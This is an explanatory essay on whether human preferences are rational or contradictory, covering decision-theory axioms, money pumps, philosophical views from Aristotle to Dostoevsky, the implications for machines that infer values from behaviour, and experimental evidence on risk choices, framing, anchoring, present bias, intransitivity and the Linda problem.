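# Are humans rational or contradictory, and what should that mean for the values given to machines?

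## What does it mean to call people rational or contradictory?

Human rationality is the capacity of people to reason, to fit their beliefs to evidence and to choose in line with what they want. Philosophers have argued since antiquity about how much of it people have, and psychologists and economists joined the debate with experiments in the twentieth century. The question is now also a design problem in artificial intelligence, because many engineers who want a machine to act on human values have it infer those values from what people do, say or rate instead of writing them in code. This approach is called value learning, and it requires a model of the people the machine learns from. People's choices are good evidence of their values if they mostly choose what they want, but if they contradict themselves, it is much less clear what the machine should conclude, or whether there is a single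 set of values for it to find.

### Three claims under one word

"People are rational" can mean that they reason logically, drawing conclusions that follow and giving up beliefs that clash. It can also mean that they choose consistently, so that their preferences fit together. More loosely, it can mean that they want good things, for themselves or for everybody. None of these claims implies another. An embezzler may reason logically and rank all his options consistently while planning to steal other people's pensions. A generous aunt who wants only good things for her family may be very bad at probability.

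Decision theory, the formal study of choice, deals mostly with consistency. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) treats consistency as a "minimal account of rationality" that leaves aside whether a person's desires are appropriate and her beliefs reasonable. In *(Ir)rationality in AI*, a survey of the field, the computer scientists Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2023) make a related distinction between rational reasoning, which follows the laws of logic, and rational behaviour, which achieves the best expected outcome by any method. They found no definition of rationality that serves every purpose. So readers learn very little from a claim like "humans are irrational" unless the writer specifies which kind of failure is meant.

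### Preference and utility

To prefer one thing to another is to judge it the more desirable of the two. If someone prefers tea to coffee, that is a fact about her and leaves open whether tea is objectively better. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed instead to define preference by choice alone, with no reference to anything mental, so that whatever she picks is what she prefers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) traces that history and notes that most economists did not go that far.

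Two axioms, or basic requirements, define a consistent ranking:

- Completeness: for any two options A and B, the person finds A at least as good as B, or B at least as good as A. If both hold, she is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if she finds A at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then she finds A at least as good as C.

On Samuelson's definition, preferences are always complete, because a person who has to choose will choose something. If preferences are judgements, they can be incomplete, meaning that a person has no ranking of some options. For example, a sensible person may be unable to rank two more people learning to read against two more people living to sixty. This is different from being indifferent. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) distinguishes the two by what happens when one option gets slightly better or worse. Someone who is indifferent between an apple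 and an orange will take the apple if a penny comes with it, but someone who cannot compare them may still have no preference. Preferences can have such gaps without conflicting, so it would be a mistake to count every gap as a contradiction.

When a person's ranking of a finite set of options is complete and transitive, one can give each option a number, called its utility, such that she always prefers the option with the higher number. If the ranking lacks either property, no such numbers exist.

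These numbers record order and nothing else, so 1, 2, 3 does as well as 1, 2, 300. To measure how strongly someone prefers one thing to another, decision theorists use lotteries. Take the encyclopedia's example of a traveller who ranks Cardiff above Bangkok and Bangkok above Amsterdam. Set the utility of Amsterdam at 0 and of Cardiff at 1. Now offer her either Bangkok for certain or a lottery between the other two cities, and raise the chance of Cardiff until she no longer minds which she gets. If that happens at a chance of 3/4, Bangkok has a utility of 3/4, because the lottery is worth

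(3/4 × 1) + (1/4 × 0) = 3/4.

This sum of each outcome's utility times its probability is the lottery's expected utility. The scale is arbitrary. If we set Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok comes out at 4, and the traveller's preferences are unchanged. So we can't compare her numbers with her neighbour's to tell which of them wants Cardiff more.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 that a person whose preferences over lotteries obey both axioms and two more can be described as maximising expected utility. The two are independence (mixing two options with the same third prospect, at the same odds, does not change how the person ranks them) and continuity (roughly, no outcome is so good or so bad that no odds could offset it). Expected utility is the prevailing theory of how to choose means to one's ends, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories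 of Rational Choice* (2022) lists four standing challenges to it: infinite value, goods that share no common measure, imprecise probabilities and aversion to risk. A person who departs from the theory may therefore have a reason for doing so.

### The money pump

The best-known reason to care about transitivity is the money pump. Suppose a collector prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay 1 dollar to exchange any item for one she prefers. She walks into a shop holding A.

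| Swap | She hands over | She receives | Paid so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | C | $1 |
| 2 | C | B | $2 |
| 3 | B | A | $3 |

She agreed to each swap because she preferred the item she was offered. She now has the item she started with and 3 dollars less, and the dealer can offer her the same swaps again.

Such a cycle can arise from comparisons that each sound reasonable. In the original example, which Gustafsson retells from a paper of 1955, an academic can have a full professorship at $5,000, an associate professorship at $5,500 or an assistant professorship at $6,000. He chooses the higher title when the salaries differ by $500, but the higher salary when they differ by $1,000. He therefore prefers full to associate, associate to assistant, and assistant to full. If a dean charges him $20 for each change of contract, after three changes he has paid $60 and is back at his first offer.

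Two assumptions weaken the argument: that the collector will always pay something for the next swap, however much she has already spent, and that she never looks ahead. Suppose she knows about all three offers in advance and reasons backwards. If she ever holds B, she will pay to get A. Taking B at the second swap would therefore leave her with A and 3 dollars poorer, which she likes less than keeping C. So she stops after the first swap, having paid 1 dollar for C, which she prefers to A. Gustafsson grants that foresight defeats the standard version and builds others meant to catch people who look ahead. He also uses the method against incomplete preferences, though in the simplest series of swaps the person is free to stop before she loses anything.

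Some philosophers question the transitivity axiom. Suppose a buyer notices mainly speed when she compares cars A and B, mainly safety when she compares B and C, and mainly beauty when she compares A and C. Larry Temkin, whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites, sees no reason why her preferences should be transitive. John Broome replies that if the comparison changes what a car is like for her, a full description of the option should include that change, and if it doesn't, her preferences must be transitive. Baumann (2022), in *Rational Intransitive Preferences*, argues that rationality requires transitivity only in some cases. Broome's reply seems to save the axiom but leave it ruling out very little, since almost any pattern of choice counts as consistent if the options are described finely enough. This dispute is about whether cyclic preferences are irrational, and nobody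 in it contests the theorem that no utility function can represent them.

### Noise, bias and conflict

People can fall short of consistency through noise or bias. Noise is random error, which averages out over many attempts, while bias is error that leans the same way each time. A shopper who has decided to eat less sugar shows noise if she occasionally grabs the wrong tin, and bias if she always takes whatever is at eye level. If a walk to work takes 30 minutes, someone who guesses 26, 34, 29 and 31 on different days is exactly right on average. Someone who guesses 19, 21, 20 and 20 is 10 minutes too low on average, and making more guesses like these would not reduce the error.

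The shopper's other troubles are conflicts rather than errors of aim. Her preferences conflict if she wants the cake and also wants to be someone who does not buy cake. Her beliefs conflict if she thinks everything on the health-food shelf is low in sugar but also believes the label on one of its packets, which puts the sugar at 40 per cent. She could hold both beliefs for years if she never compared them. Her actions conflict with the value she professes if she tells her friends that she buys only fair-trade coffee and then buys the cheap kind. She may have been insincere or weak-willed, or she may have found the price too high that week.

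An observer can easily mistake random slips for contradictory preferences. A man who firmly ranks A above B and B above C might still slip one time in ten, independently, on each comparison. His three recorded choices would then have a (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1) + (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9), or 9 per cent, chance of forming a cycle, even though his preferences are not cyclic. An experimenter who records a cycle has to rule out such slips before concluding anything about the man's values.

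### What "essentially" adds

The statement that people often contradict themselves is a claim about frequency, which more time or better schooling might lower. Calling people *essentially* contradictory is a stronger claim, that contradictions are part of what a human being is. Experiments can measure how often people contradict themselves, but the stronger claim also needs an argument about what contradictions would remain after better schooling.

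"Essentially rational" is just as hard to define, and Aristotle, the classical source for it, makes a more modest claim than is often assumed. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he looks for what is peculiar to human beings. He rules out nutrition and growth, which plants share, and perception, which horses and oxen share, leaving the active life of the part of the soul that has reason. Later writers shortened this to "rational animal". But Aristotle distinguishes having reason from using it, and in the *Metaphysics*, in the English text on IntraText, he adds that a power involving reason can produce opposite results, as medical knowledge can produce health or disease, whereas heat can only heat.

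So Aristotle can accept most of the failures above. He notes that the same man will often identify happiness with health when he is ill and with wealth when he is poor. In people of weak will he finds an element that "fights against and resists" reason, and he compares them to someone with a paralysed limb that swings left when he means to move it right. He thinks people become just or unjust, temperate or self-indulgent, by habit, and does not claim that human wants are good by nature. Showing that people reason badly does not refute his position, since only a creature that can reason can reason badly. But the position is of little use for predicting what anyone will choose.

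In *Pascal's Pensées*, the notes for a defence of Christianity that he left at his death in 1662, the French mathematician Blaise Pascal treats the conflict between reason and the passions as central to every human being. Some people have tried to renounce their passions and others their reason, but neither group can manage it, so a human being is "always divided against, and opposed to himself". Pascal still accepts the capacity that Aristotle described, and says people are capable of truth and happiness, though they possess no constant or satisfactory truth. He also writes that all people, including those who hang themselves, share the single aim of happiness.

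Pascal denies that people can reach it by their own efforts. He explains this by the Fall, saying that people are no longer in the state in which God created them. This affects whether we can call people "essentially" contradictory, because on his account the contradiction is universal and no philosophy cures it, but it was not part of the original design. A reader who rejects the theology can still accept that people are contradictory, but needs another reason to think the contradiction is permanent.

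Fyodor Dostoevsky's *Notes from Underground* (1864, available in English at Project Gutenberg) raises a different objection. Young (2012) reads the novel mainly as an answer to Nikolai Chernyshevsky, a Russian radical who taught rational egoism, the doctrine that people pursue their own advantage and will behave well once they understand where it lies. Dostoevsky's narrator, the "underground man", describes a friend who eloquently explains how reason requires him to act, then does the opposite within a quarter of an hour, without any outside provocation. The friend can't be acting out of ignorance, because he has just given the correct account himself. The narrator concludes that people want independent choice more than any benefit on the economists' lists. He says that reason satisfies perhaps a twentieth of a person's capacity for life, and that a man shown by mathematics that he is a piano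 key, played by the laws of nature, will do something perverse to prove he is not.

The narrator himself raises the objection that if people value independence that highly, it is one more advantage, and a man who gives up other advantages for it is being consistent. That seems right in many cases, since a utility function can give weight to choosing for oneself. It is harder to account for a man who will act against any table of his desires *because* somebody has drawn it up, since adding his defiance to the table gives him something new to defy. We can't learn from a novel how many people are like that, and this narrator interrupts himself to say he is joking. But he also presses a question that Aristotle and Pascal do not, which is how anyone knows that reforming people's wills to fit reason would be desirable, even if it were possible.

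### How a machine infers what people want

A reward function assigns each outcome or action a number for how much someone wants it. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer gives the machine a reward function, and the machine searches for behaviour that scores well. In inverse reinforcement learning, the machine starts from recorded behaviour and searches for a reward function that would explain it.

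Suppose a heating controller logs the first setting a resident chooses when she comes home to a cold house. Every evening she turns the dial to 28 degrees. The controller tests several candidate reward functions: she might like the room at 20 degrees, like it at 28, or care mostly about the bill. For each candidate, it predicts what a person with those preferences would do, and it keeps the candidates whose predictions match the log. These predictions depend on what the controller assumes about how she chooses. If it assumes that she understands her heating and chooses accordingly, it infers that she likes 28 degrees. In fact she likes 20, but wrongly believes that a higher setting on her simple thermostat warms the room faster.

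Designers commonly account for noise by allowing for random slips. Her mistake is a bias that she repeats every evening, so a longer log only makes the controller more confident in the wrong answer. Citing evidence that people reason and act irrationally, Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi conclude that engineers should build machines that do not assume others are perfectly rational. That is sound advice, but it doesn't specify what the machine should assume instead.

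No reward function can reproduce the collector's choices, because her preferences are cyclic. The function would have to give A a higher number than B, B a higher number than C, and C a higher number than A, which is impossible. A program built to return a reward function will still return one, and that function will misdescribe at least one of her three preferences.

Value learning in the wider sense can draw on other evidence, and each kind requires its own assumption. A machine that learns from what people say about their values relies on them knowing those values and reporting them honestly, so the fair-trade shopper would mislead it. One that learns from ratings relies on raters having an opinion and giving much the same rating next week. Whatever the evidence, a designer who has the machine act on what it inferred also assumes that what people want is good, or at least good enough to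 serve. Observation does not support that assumption. Even if a machine learned the embezzler's reward function without error, whether to help him would still be an open question.

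## How inconsistent are people when they are tested?

Experimenters test consistency by asking two questions that differ only in something the rules of rational choice treat as irrelevant, such as the wording or an arbitrary number. If the answers differ, the person has either broken a rule or made a slip. Experimenters need many people or many repetitions to tell which, and much of the recent dispute is about whether the famous experiments had enough of either.

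### Choices under risk

In 1953, the French economist Maurice Allais published the best-known challenge to expected utility theory. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and colleagues, in *Common Ratio and Common Consequence Effects Arise from True Preferences*, tested a version of it on students in Zurich, with prizes in Swiss francs.

| | Safer option | Riskier option |
|---|---|---|
| Choice 1 | 17 francs for certain | 80% chance of 17, 15% chance of 23, 5% chance of nothing |
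| Choice 2 | 20% chance of 17 francs | 15% chance of 23 francs |

Choice 2 is choice 1 with an 80 per cent chance of 17 francs taken out of both options. Set the utility of winning nothing at 0. Someone who takes the certain 17 francs in choice 1 has

u(17) > 0.80 × u(17) + 0.15 × u(23).

Subtracting 0.80 × u(17) from both sides leaves 0.20 × u(17) > 0.15 × u(23), so she should also take the safer option in choice 2. Many people switch to the riskier one, which breaks the independence axiom.

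The common ratio effect is a similar violation of expected utility theory. Most people prefer 16 francs for certain to an 80 per cent chance of 21. But if an experimenter divides both chances by four, many of the same people switch, preferring a 20 per cent chance of 21 francs to a 25 per cent chance of 16.

In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed prospect theory to explain patterns like these. In their theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses, give small probabilities too much weight and place extra value on certainty. Their evidence came from students and academics in three countries, with 64 to 141 people answering each question. Ruggeri, Alí and colleagues (2020), in *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk*, put the questions to 4,098 people in 19 countries. The results replicated for 94 per cent of the questions, and for 12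 of the 13 contrasts between questions that test the theory. Most effects were smaller than in 1979. The weakest was the reflection effect, the tendency to avoid risk when choosing between gains and seek it when choosing between losses, which replicated in only 73 per cent of the country-level tests.

But a large sample does not rule out noise, because random errors do not always cancel. Suppose someone prefers the safer option in both common ratio choices. When the safer option is 16 francs for certain, her preference is strong and she rarely picks the other by mistake. Dividing the chances by four also divides the difference in expected utility by four, so she makes that mistake much more often. As a result, a group of people with consistent preferences would appear to switch towards risk. McGranaghan and colleagues made this objection in 2024. When they asked people to value each option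 instead of choosing between them, they found little sign of the effect on average.

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues accept the objection to the older evidence and answer it with a different kind of data. They had 115 students make each choice 11 times and recorded how long every answer took. People tend to answer easy questions both faster and more accurately, so slips are usually slow. The researchers credited a student with a preference for x over y only if

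p(x) × F<sub>x</sub>(t) ≥ p(y) × F<sub>y</sub>(t) for every time t,

where p(x) is the share of occasions on which she chose x, and F<sub>x</sub>(t) is the fraction of those choices that took her no longer than t. In words, whatever deadline we set, she must have picked x at least as often as y before it. They prove that no model of noise in a very wide class can then explain her answers unless she really prefers x.

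The test identified a preference in 89 per cent of cases, and the common ratio effect was still clear. In three sets of lotteries, between 52 and 65 per cent of students preferred the riskier option when both options were uncertain, but only 9 to 14 per cent did when the safer one was guaranteed. Allais's effect was weaker and appeared in only two of three sets, at about 52 per cent against 34 to 37 per cent. When students faced the same choice 11 times, they gave the same answer every time in only 42 per cent of cases, and every student changed their answer at least once.

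### The way of asking

Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported in 1971 that many people choose one bet over another but put a higher price on the bet they rejected. The safe bet offers a high probability of a small prize, such as an almost certain 4 dollars. The long shot offers a larger prize with a lower probability, such as a one-in-three chance of 16 dollars. In the first experiment, 127 of 173 students put a higher price on the long shot every time they had chosen the safe bet.

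A student might price the long shot at 5 dollars and the safe bet at 3.50, yet choose the safe bet over the long shot. She would also prefer the long shot to 4 dollars in cash, and the 4 dollars to the safe bet, so her preferences would run in a circle, like the collector's in the money pump. In 1979 the economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit this finding, but they paid their subjects real money and still found the reversals. According to Alós-Ferrer and colleagues, later studies have also typically found prices biased relative to choices. Pricing a lottery may therefore introduce its own distortion, which is one reason to doubt that McGranaghan's valuations settle the question of the common ratio effect.

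People often choose differently when the same options are described in different words, which is called a framing effect. In 1981 Tversky and Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes to fight an imaginary disease expected to kill 600 people. When the first programme was described as saving 200 people for certain, 72 per cent chose it over a one-third chance of saving everyone. Only 22 per cent of another group chose the same programme when it was described as letting 400 people die for certain. Many Labs, a project that repeated well-known experiments in 36 samples, found the effect again in 2014 at roughly half its original size. Ruggeri's team also tested framing, using choices about money, and found the effect in all 19 countries.

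These experiments show that wording changes what people choose, although the 1981 study compared separate groups and so did not show any individual contradicting themselves. Researchers also dispute whether the two descriptions are equivalent. The psychologist David Mandel pointed out that a reader may take "200 people will be saved" to mean *at least* 200, which would be a good reason to prefer it. That reading could account for some of the 1981 result, but it doesn't explain why people set prices that contradict their choices.

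*Position*, a paper by Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) on the human ratings used to train language models, treats preference reversals and framing effects as evidence that people construct their preferences. On this view, which the paper takes from Slovic, people form a preference when asked, from whatever considerations seem relevant at that moment, rather than consulting a complete ranking they already have. A different question brings different considerations to mind.

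### Irrelevant numbers

In a study published in 2003, Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec asked 55 business students whether they would buy each of several goods for a dollar price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then asked for the most they would pay. Students with digits in the top fifth offered an average of 56 dollars for a cordless keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth offered 16 dollars.

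Each student's prices were still in a sensible order. More than 95 per cent offered more for the keyboard than for a trackball, and more for the better of two wines. The researchers called this pattern "coherent arbitrariness". It is a problem for anyone who treats consistency as a sign of real preferences, because any one student's list of prices would have looked fine on its own, and the arbitrariness showed up only when the researchers compared students.

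It is unclear how strong the effect is. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis found only weak anchoring in 2012 when they tried similar methods with ordinary goods. In 2020 Ioannidis, Offerman and Sloof used an obviously random number as the anchor when they asked a large sample of people to value a bottle of wine, and found no effect. A 2021 analysis of 53 studies by Li, Maniadis and Sedikides found that anchors had a moderate effect on prices on average. So the threefold differences in the original study look extreme, and people seem better able to ignore an arbitrary number than that study suggested. They have more reason to follow an anchor that seems informative, as when a shopper who knows little about keyboards is guided by a suggested price.

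### Now and later

Someone reverses a preference over time if he plans one thing and then does another without having learned anything new. Suppose a clerk has to do an hour of paperwork on Monday or 70 minutes on Tuesday. A week ahead, he chooses Monday, but on Monday morning he puts it off until Tuesday.

A simple model reproduces this by giving full weight to whatever happens today and a lower weight, say 0.8, to everything later. Economists call the extra weight on today present bias. A week ahead, both dates are in the future, so the clerk compares 0.8 × 60 = 48 with 0.8 × 70 = 56 and picks Monday as less unpleasant. On Monday the hour counts in full, so he compares 60 with 56 and waits. Impatience alone would not produce the switch, because if he discounted each day of delay by the same percentage, the two dates would keep their order however far off they were.

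In 1998, Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen found such reversals among office workers in Amsterdam. More of them picked an unhealthy snack when they would eat it at once than when they were choosing for the following week. The pattern is less clear with money. In 2021, Imai, Rutter and Camerer analysed 220 estimates of present bias from experiments in which people spread payments or tasks over several dates. They found that people are present-biased on average, but that estimates vary a great deal between studies and researchers had probably over-reported the effect somewhat. The kind of reward accounted for much of the variation, with less bias for money than for things like work. This is roughly what we should expect, since people need not spend money on the day they receive it, but they can't store up a snack they have eaten or an hour of tedium they have avoided.

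### Opinions that do not last

People give inconsistent answers about policy as well as about bets and purchases. The political scientist Philip Converse studied Americans who had answered the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. Ghafouri and colleagues summarise his 1964 paper as finding that the correlation between a person's answers at different times was quite low on several issues, and that many people answered more or less at random.

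Converse distinguished random answers from changes of mind by comparing answers over time. If people gradually change their opinions, their answers should match less closely after four years than after two. On a question about leaving electric power and housing to private business, the answers matched about equally well over both periods. That fits a population in which some people hold a firm view throughout and the rest in effect answer at random each time. Converse called these random answers "non-attitudes". Ghafouri and colleagues write that people give such answers to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and that the distribution of answers changes dramatically when a survey offers "I don't know".

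Christopher Achen replied in 1975 that a person can hold a steady opinion and still answer a vague question unreliably. Averaging several answers can help test this, because it reduces the noise from vague questions but does not create a stable opinion where none exists. In 2008 Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder averaged each person's answers to several questions on the same broad issue and found opinions far more stable than single answers suggested. One answer to one policy question therefore seems to be poor evidence of what someone thinks. It is much less certain whether most people have no opinion, and this may well differ between economic policy in general and a particular bill on electric power.

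### Do preferences run in circles?

A separate body of research tests whether people's preferences are transitive, meaning that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. In 1969 Tversky offered eight students five gambles in which a slightly larger prize always came with a slightly smaller chance of winning. In 2007 dollars, the gambles ranged from a 7/24 chance of $28.00 to an 11/24 chance of $22.40. Each student faced every pair 20 times. Tversky counted a student as preferring the gamble the student chose more than half the time. By this measure he found cycles, in which a student preferred A to B and B to C, but C to A.

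Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, argue that majority counts like this can produce an artificial cycle. Their example is an adviser who always meets her student at whichever of two places is closer to where she has just taught.

| Day | Her ranking by distance |
|---|---|
| Monday | Alumni centre, library, coffee shop |
| Wednesday | Library, coffee shop, alumni centre |
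| Friday | Coffee shop, alumni centre, library |

During a term, she picks the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each two times in three. Her majority choices form a cycle, even though her ranking on any given day is consistent.

They propose a different test. Write P(A, B) for the probability that someone chooses A over B. If she has some transitive ranking each time she chooses, then for any three options

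P(A, B) + P(B, C) − P(A, C) ≤ 1.

To see why, suppose she ranks A above B on 90 per cent of occasions and B above C on 90 per cent. Both must hold on at least 80 per cent of occasions, and if her rankings are transitive, she also ranks A above C on those occasions. If she chooses A over C only 70 per cent of the time, the sum is 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 = 1.1, which is above the limit of 1, so no mixture of transitive rankings can explain her choices. The adviser's sum is 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1, which is just within the limit.

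When Regenwetter and colleagues reanalysed the results of Tversky's eight students, they found that six had broken the limit, but only one by more than chance would explain. Tversky had picked these eight from 18 volunteers because they seemed prone to cycles. Of 107 sets of results from other studies, each pooled across participants, four broke the limit significantly. The researchers then ran their own experiment with 18 unscreened students, who each made 818 choices across three sets of gambles. Of the 54 records, two broke the limit significantly, and both came from the same student. Even if everyone were transitive, a test at the usual 5 per cent threshold could produce two or three false positives in 54 records.

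This is strong evidence that cycles are much rarer than textbooks suggested, but the test favours transitivity because it lets people change their ranking between choices. Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, disputed modelling this variation as a fresh draw from a mixture of preferences at every choice. But his own replications also suggest that cycles are rare. *Risky decision making*, a 2016 paper, lists two of them alongside the study by Regenwetter's team as attempts that did not reproduce Tversky's pattern. Ranyard and Taylor, in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, interpret the evidence differently, describing a review of six replications in which many individuals' majority choices formed predictable cycles, which are harder to attribute to chance. Someone like the adviser could still produce such a cycle, though.

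More data of the same kind may not resolve this. *Nontransitive Preferences and Stochastic Rationalizability* (2023) proves that, for a large class of models, cyclic preferences and randomly varying transitive ones produce the same choice frequencies. Telling them apart therefore requires other evidence, and Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani again use response times in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (2024). If cycles were mostly mistakes, at least one choice in each should tend to be slow. They looked at two existing experiments on lotteries. In one, participants' majority choices formed a cycle in 21 per cent of the cases where one was possible, and every choice was fast in 54 per cent of those cycles. In the other, the figures were 15 and 90 per cent.

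They then applied the stricter test described earlier, which requires every preference in a cycle to hold at any deadline. In the second experiment, participant 26 had a majority cycle with shares of 55, 80 and 60 per cent, but one of the three preferences failed the test. Participant 27 had a cycle with shares of 65, 90 and 60 per cent, and all three preferences passed. He preferred a 41 per cent chance of $400 to a 38 per cent chance of $425, and the $425 gamble to a 35 per cent chance of $450, but he preferred the $450 gamble to the $400 one. Participant 26 also satisfies the inequality, at 0.95, while participant 27 violates it, at 1.15, although a figure that close to 1 could be luck.

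Participant 27's cycle is the most common type. People accept a little less money for a slightly better chance of winning, do it again, and then switch back to the larger prize when the difference in money is big enough to notice. The academic choosing between titles and salaries did much the same. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues conclude that a substantial share of cycles are genuine, and I see no easy way to explain participant 27's choices by rankings that change but stay orderly, like the adviser's.

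Tversky's students also had to pick one gamble every time, so a student who was indifferent, or who could not compare the two, had to guess, and guesses can easily form cycles. In the lottery experiment in *Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis* (2024), people did not have to choose, and the share who broke transitivity at least once fell from 25 per cent at the start to 12 per cent by the end. In *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, Gerasimou (2021) let 138 people choose more than one item from each of 50 menus of consumer goods. Most came close to maximising a utility function once he allowed for ties, and they typically had more than three ties each.

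### Scoring a whole set of choices

Counting violations gives a small slip the same weight as a serious contradiction, so economists also measure how serious the violations are. Suppose a shopper has 10 dollars on each of two days.

| | Price of tea | Price of cake | She buys | Cost of the other day's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | $1 | $2 | 2 teas, 4 cakes | $8 |
| Day 2 | $2 | $1 | 4 teas, 2 cakes | $8 |

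On each day she could have bought the other day's basket and kept 2 dollars, so her choices imply that she prefers each basket to the other. Afriat's critical cost efficiency index measures her consistency by shrinking both budgets on paper until this contradiction disappears. At 8 dollars, or 80 per cent of the original budget, she could only just have afforded the other basket, and her choices no longer show a strict preference in both directions. Her score is 0.8, while a perfectly consistent shopper scores 1. One can read the score as the fraction of her money that she used consistently.

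Choi and colleagues applied this score in 2014 to 1,182 Dutch adults. Each made 25 choices about how to split a budget between two accounts, knowing that only one account, picked at random, would pay out. The average score was 0.88, which means that budgets had to shrink by about 12 per cent on average to remove the contradictions. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with 15 to 19 per cent more household wealth. This correlation suggests the score measures something that matters outside the laboratory, but it doesn't show that consistency makes people wealthier. A high score also doesn't mean that someone chose well, since a person who put everything in the same account every time, whatever the prices, would score a perfect 1.

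Most contradictions in such data involve two choices that conflict directly, as the shopper's do, without a long chain of comparisons. In an analysis of consumers choosing among many products, *Does Anxiety Improve Economic Decision-Making?* (2026) reports an average rate of violations due to transitivity of only 7.7 per cent.

Consistency within one set of questions may also fail to carry over to the next. *How Do People Evaluate Non-Ideal Budgets?* (2025) reports on 76 people who compared ways of dividing a budget among several issues. Within each group of comparisons, 69 of them were perfectly transitive, but only 26 kept the same order of preference when the experimenters transformed the options and asked again.

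### Which inconsistencies hold up

The common ratio effect has the best support, since it held up in a test across 19 countries and under a method designed to remove noise. Framing effects and the gap between choosing and pricing are also robust, though framing effects are weaker than they first appeared. Plain variability in people's choices is at least as well established as any of these effects. Preference reversals over time look real for food and effort but small for money. Genuine cycles in preferences are uncommon, and most of the evidence for them comes from gambles that make them likely. The doubtful cases are large effects of obviously random numbers on prices, the reflection effect in some countries, and the claim that most people have no political opinions at all.

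An effect that appears reliably across a group can still be absent in a given person. In the 19-country study, about 44 per cent of the choices fitted expected utility and prospect theory equally well, 47 per cent fitted prospect theory alone, and 9 per cent fitted neither. Each person had 13 chances to depart from expected utility in the way prospect theory predicts, and the most common number of departures was five. In another large study, whose participants were mostly poor with numbers, the most common number was two, and nobody showed all nine of the anomalies that the researchers tested.

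## Do these failures show that people are irrational by nature?

Experiments show how people answer under particular conditions. Whether their apparent errors are part of human nature also depends on what causes them, whether they really are errors, and whether better teaching would correct them. Psychologists and philosophers have argued about this since the 1970s, mostly over judgements of probability, where mathematics seems to settle which answer is right.

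### Mental shortcuts

Kahneman and Tversky traced many errors to heuristics, rules of thumb that let people answer a hard question by answering an easier one. In his Nobel lecture, Kahneman (2003) places such intuitive judgements between automatic perception and deliberate reasoning. The most relevant heuristic here is representativeness. Someone estimating how likely a man is to be an engineer judges how closely the man resembles a typical engineer.

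Judging how common something is by how typical it seems usually works, because typical things tend to be common. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, asked one group of students whether it was more typical of a Hollywood actress to have been divorced more than four times or to vote Democratic, and 65 per cent chose the divorces. In another group, 83 per cent thought that more Hollywood actresses voted Democratic than had been divorced more than four times. So anyone who judges numbers by typicality will sometimes be wrong, and in a predictable direction.

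People who judge by resemblance also tend to neglect base rates, meaning how common something is to begin with. *Ending the Rationality Wars* (Samuels, Stich and Bishop, 2002) describes a question that Casscells and colleagues put to staff and students at Harvard Medical School in 1978. A disease affects 1 person in 1,000, and a test for it gives a false positive in 5 per cent of healthy people. How likely is it that someone who tests positive has the disease? If the test catches every real case, among 1,000 people it will flag the one who is ill and about 50 who are healthy, so the answer is about 1 in 51, or 2 per cent. Only 18 per cent of the Harvard group came close, and 45 per cent answered 95 per cent.

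This is a bias rather than noise, since so many people made the same mistake and medical training did not prevent it. But Kahneman and Tversky thought the same shortcuts that lead to bad judgements also lead to many good ones.

### The Linda problem

The most disputed example is a question about a fictional woman called Linda, who is 31, single, bright and outspoken. She studied philosophy, cared about discrimination as a student and went on anti-nuclear demonstrations. People are asked whether it is more probable that she is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement.

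The second can't be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. This follows from the conjunction rule, P(A and B) ≤ P(A). Tversky and Kahneman wrote the description to fit a feminist and not a bank teller, and 85 per cent of 142 students broke the rule. The researchers then tried several ways of making the error easier to notice.

| Version of the question | Share who broke the rule |
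|---|---|
| Pick the more probable statement | 85% |
| Rate each statement from 1 to 9 | 82% |
| Rate them, with "bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" | 57% |
| Choose which statement to bet on for $10 | 56% |
| Rate each from 1 to 9, asked of graduate students with several statistics courses | 36% |

Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999), in *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited*, suggest that many of these people made no mistake about probability, because they did not take "probable" in its mathematical sense. In ordinary conversation we assume that what a speaker tells us is relevant. Linda's life story would be irrelevant if the question were only about whether one group contains another, so a sensible listener takes "probable" to mean something like "plausible, given her story".

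They tested this on 18 students in Munich, and 15 broke the rule. When they asked the students to explain the word "probability" to an imagined foreigner, only 7 of the 39 explanations were mathematical. In a second experiment, some students first rated how typical Linda was of each group, which gave the description a purpose. Among students asked to think aloud, 27 per cent of those who had rated her first broke the rule, compared with 82 per cent of those who had not. Among students who did not think aloud, the figures were 59 and 88 per cent.

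The error rate usually falls much further when the question is about frequencies. For example, people can be asked how many of 200 women who fit Linda's description are bank tellers, and how many are both bank tellers and active feminists. Someone who answers 10 for bank tellers can easily see that the number who are also active feminists can't be 12. Hertwig and Gigerenzer give a median error rate of 17 per cent for frequency questions and 87 per cent for ranking by probability. They credit Tversky and Kahneman with discovering that frequency questions reduce the error.

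The comparison exaggerates the effect of the word "frequency" by itself. People who estimate numbers make fewer errors than people who rank statements, and this accounts for about 30 of the 70 percentage points. One of the five experiments with frequencies found an error rate of 85 per cent, though it is unclear whether its researchers asked for frequencies or percentages.

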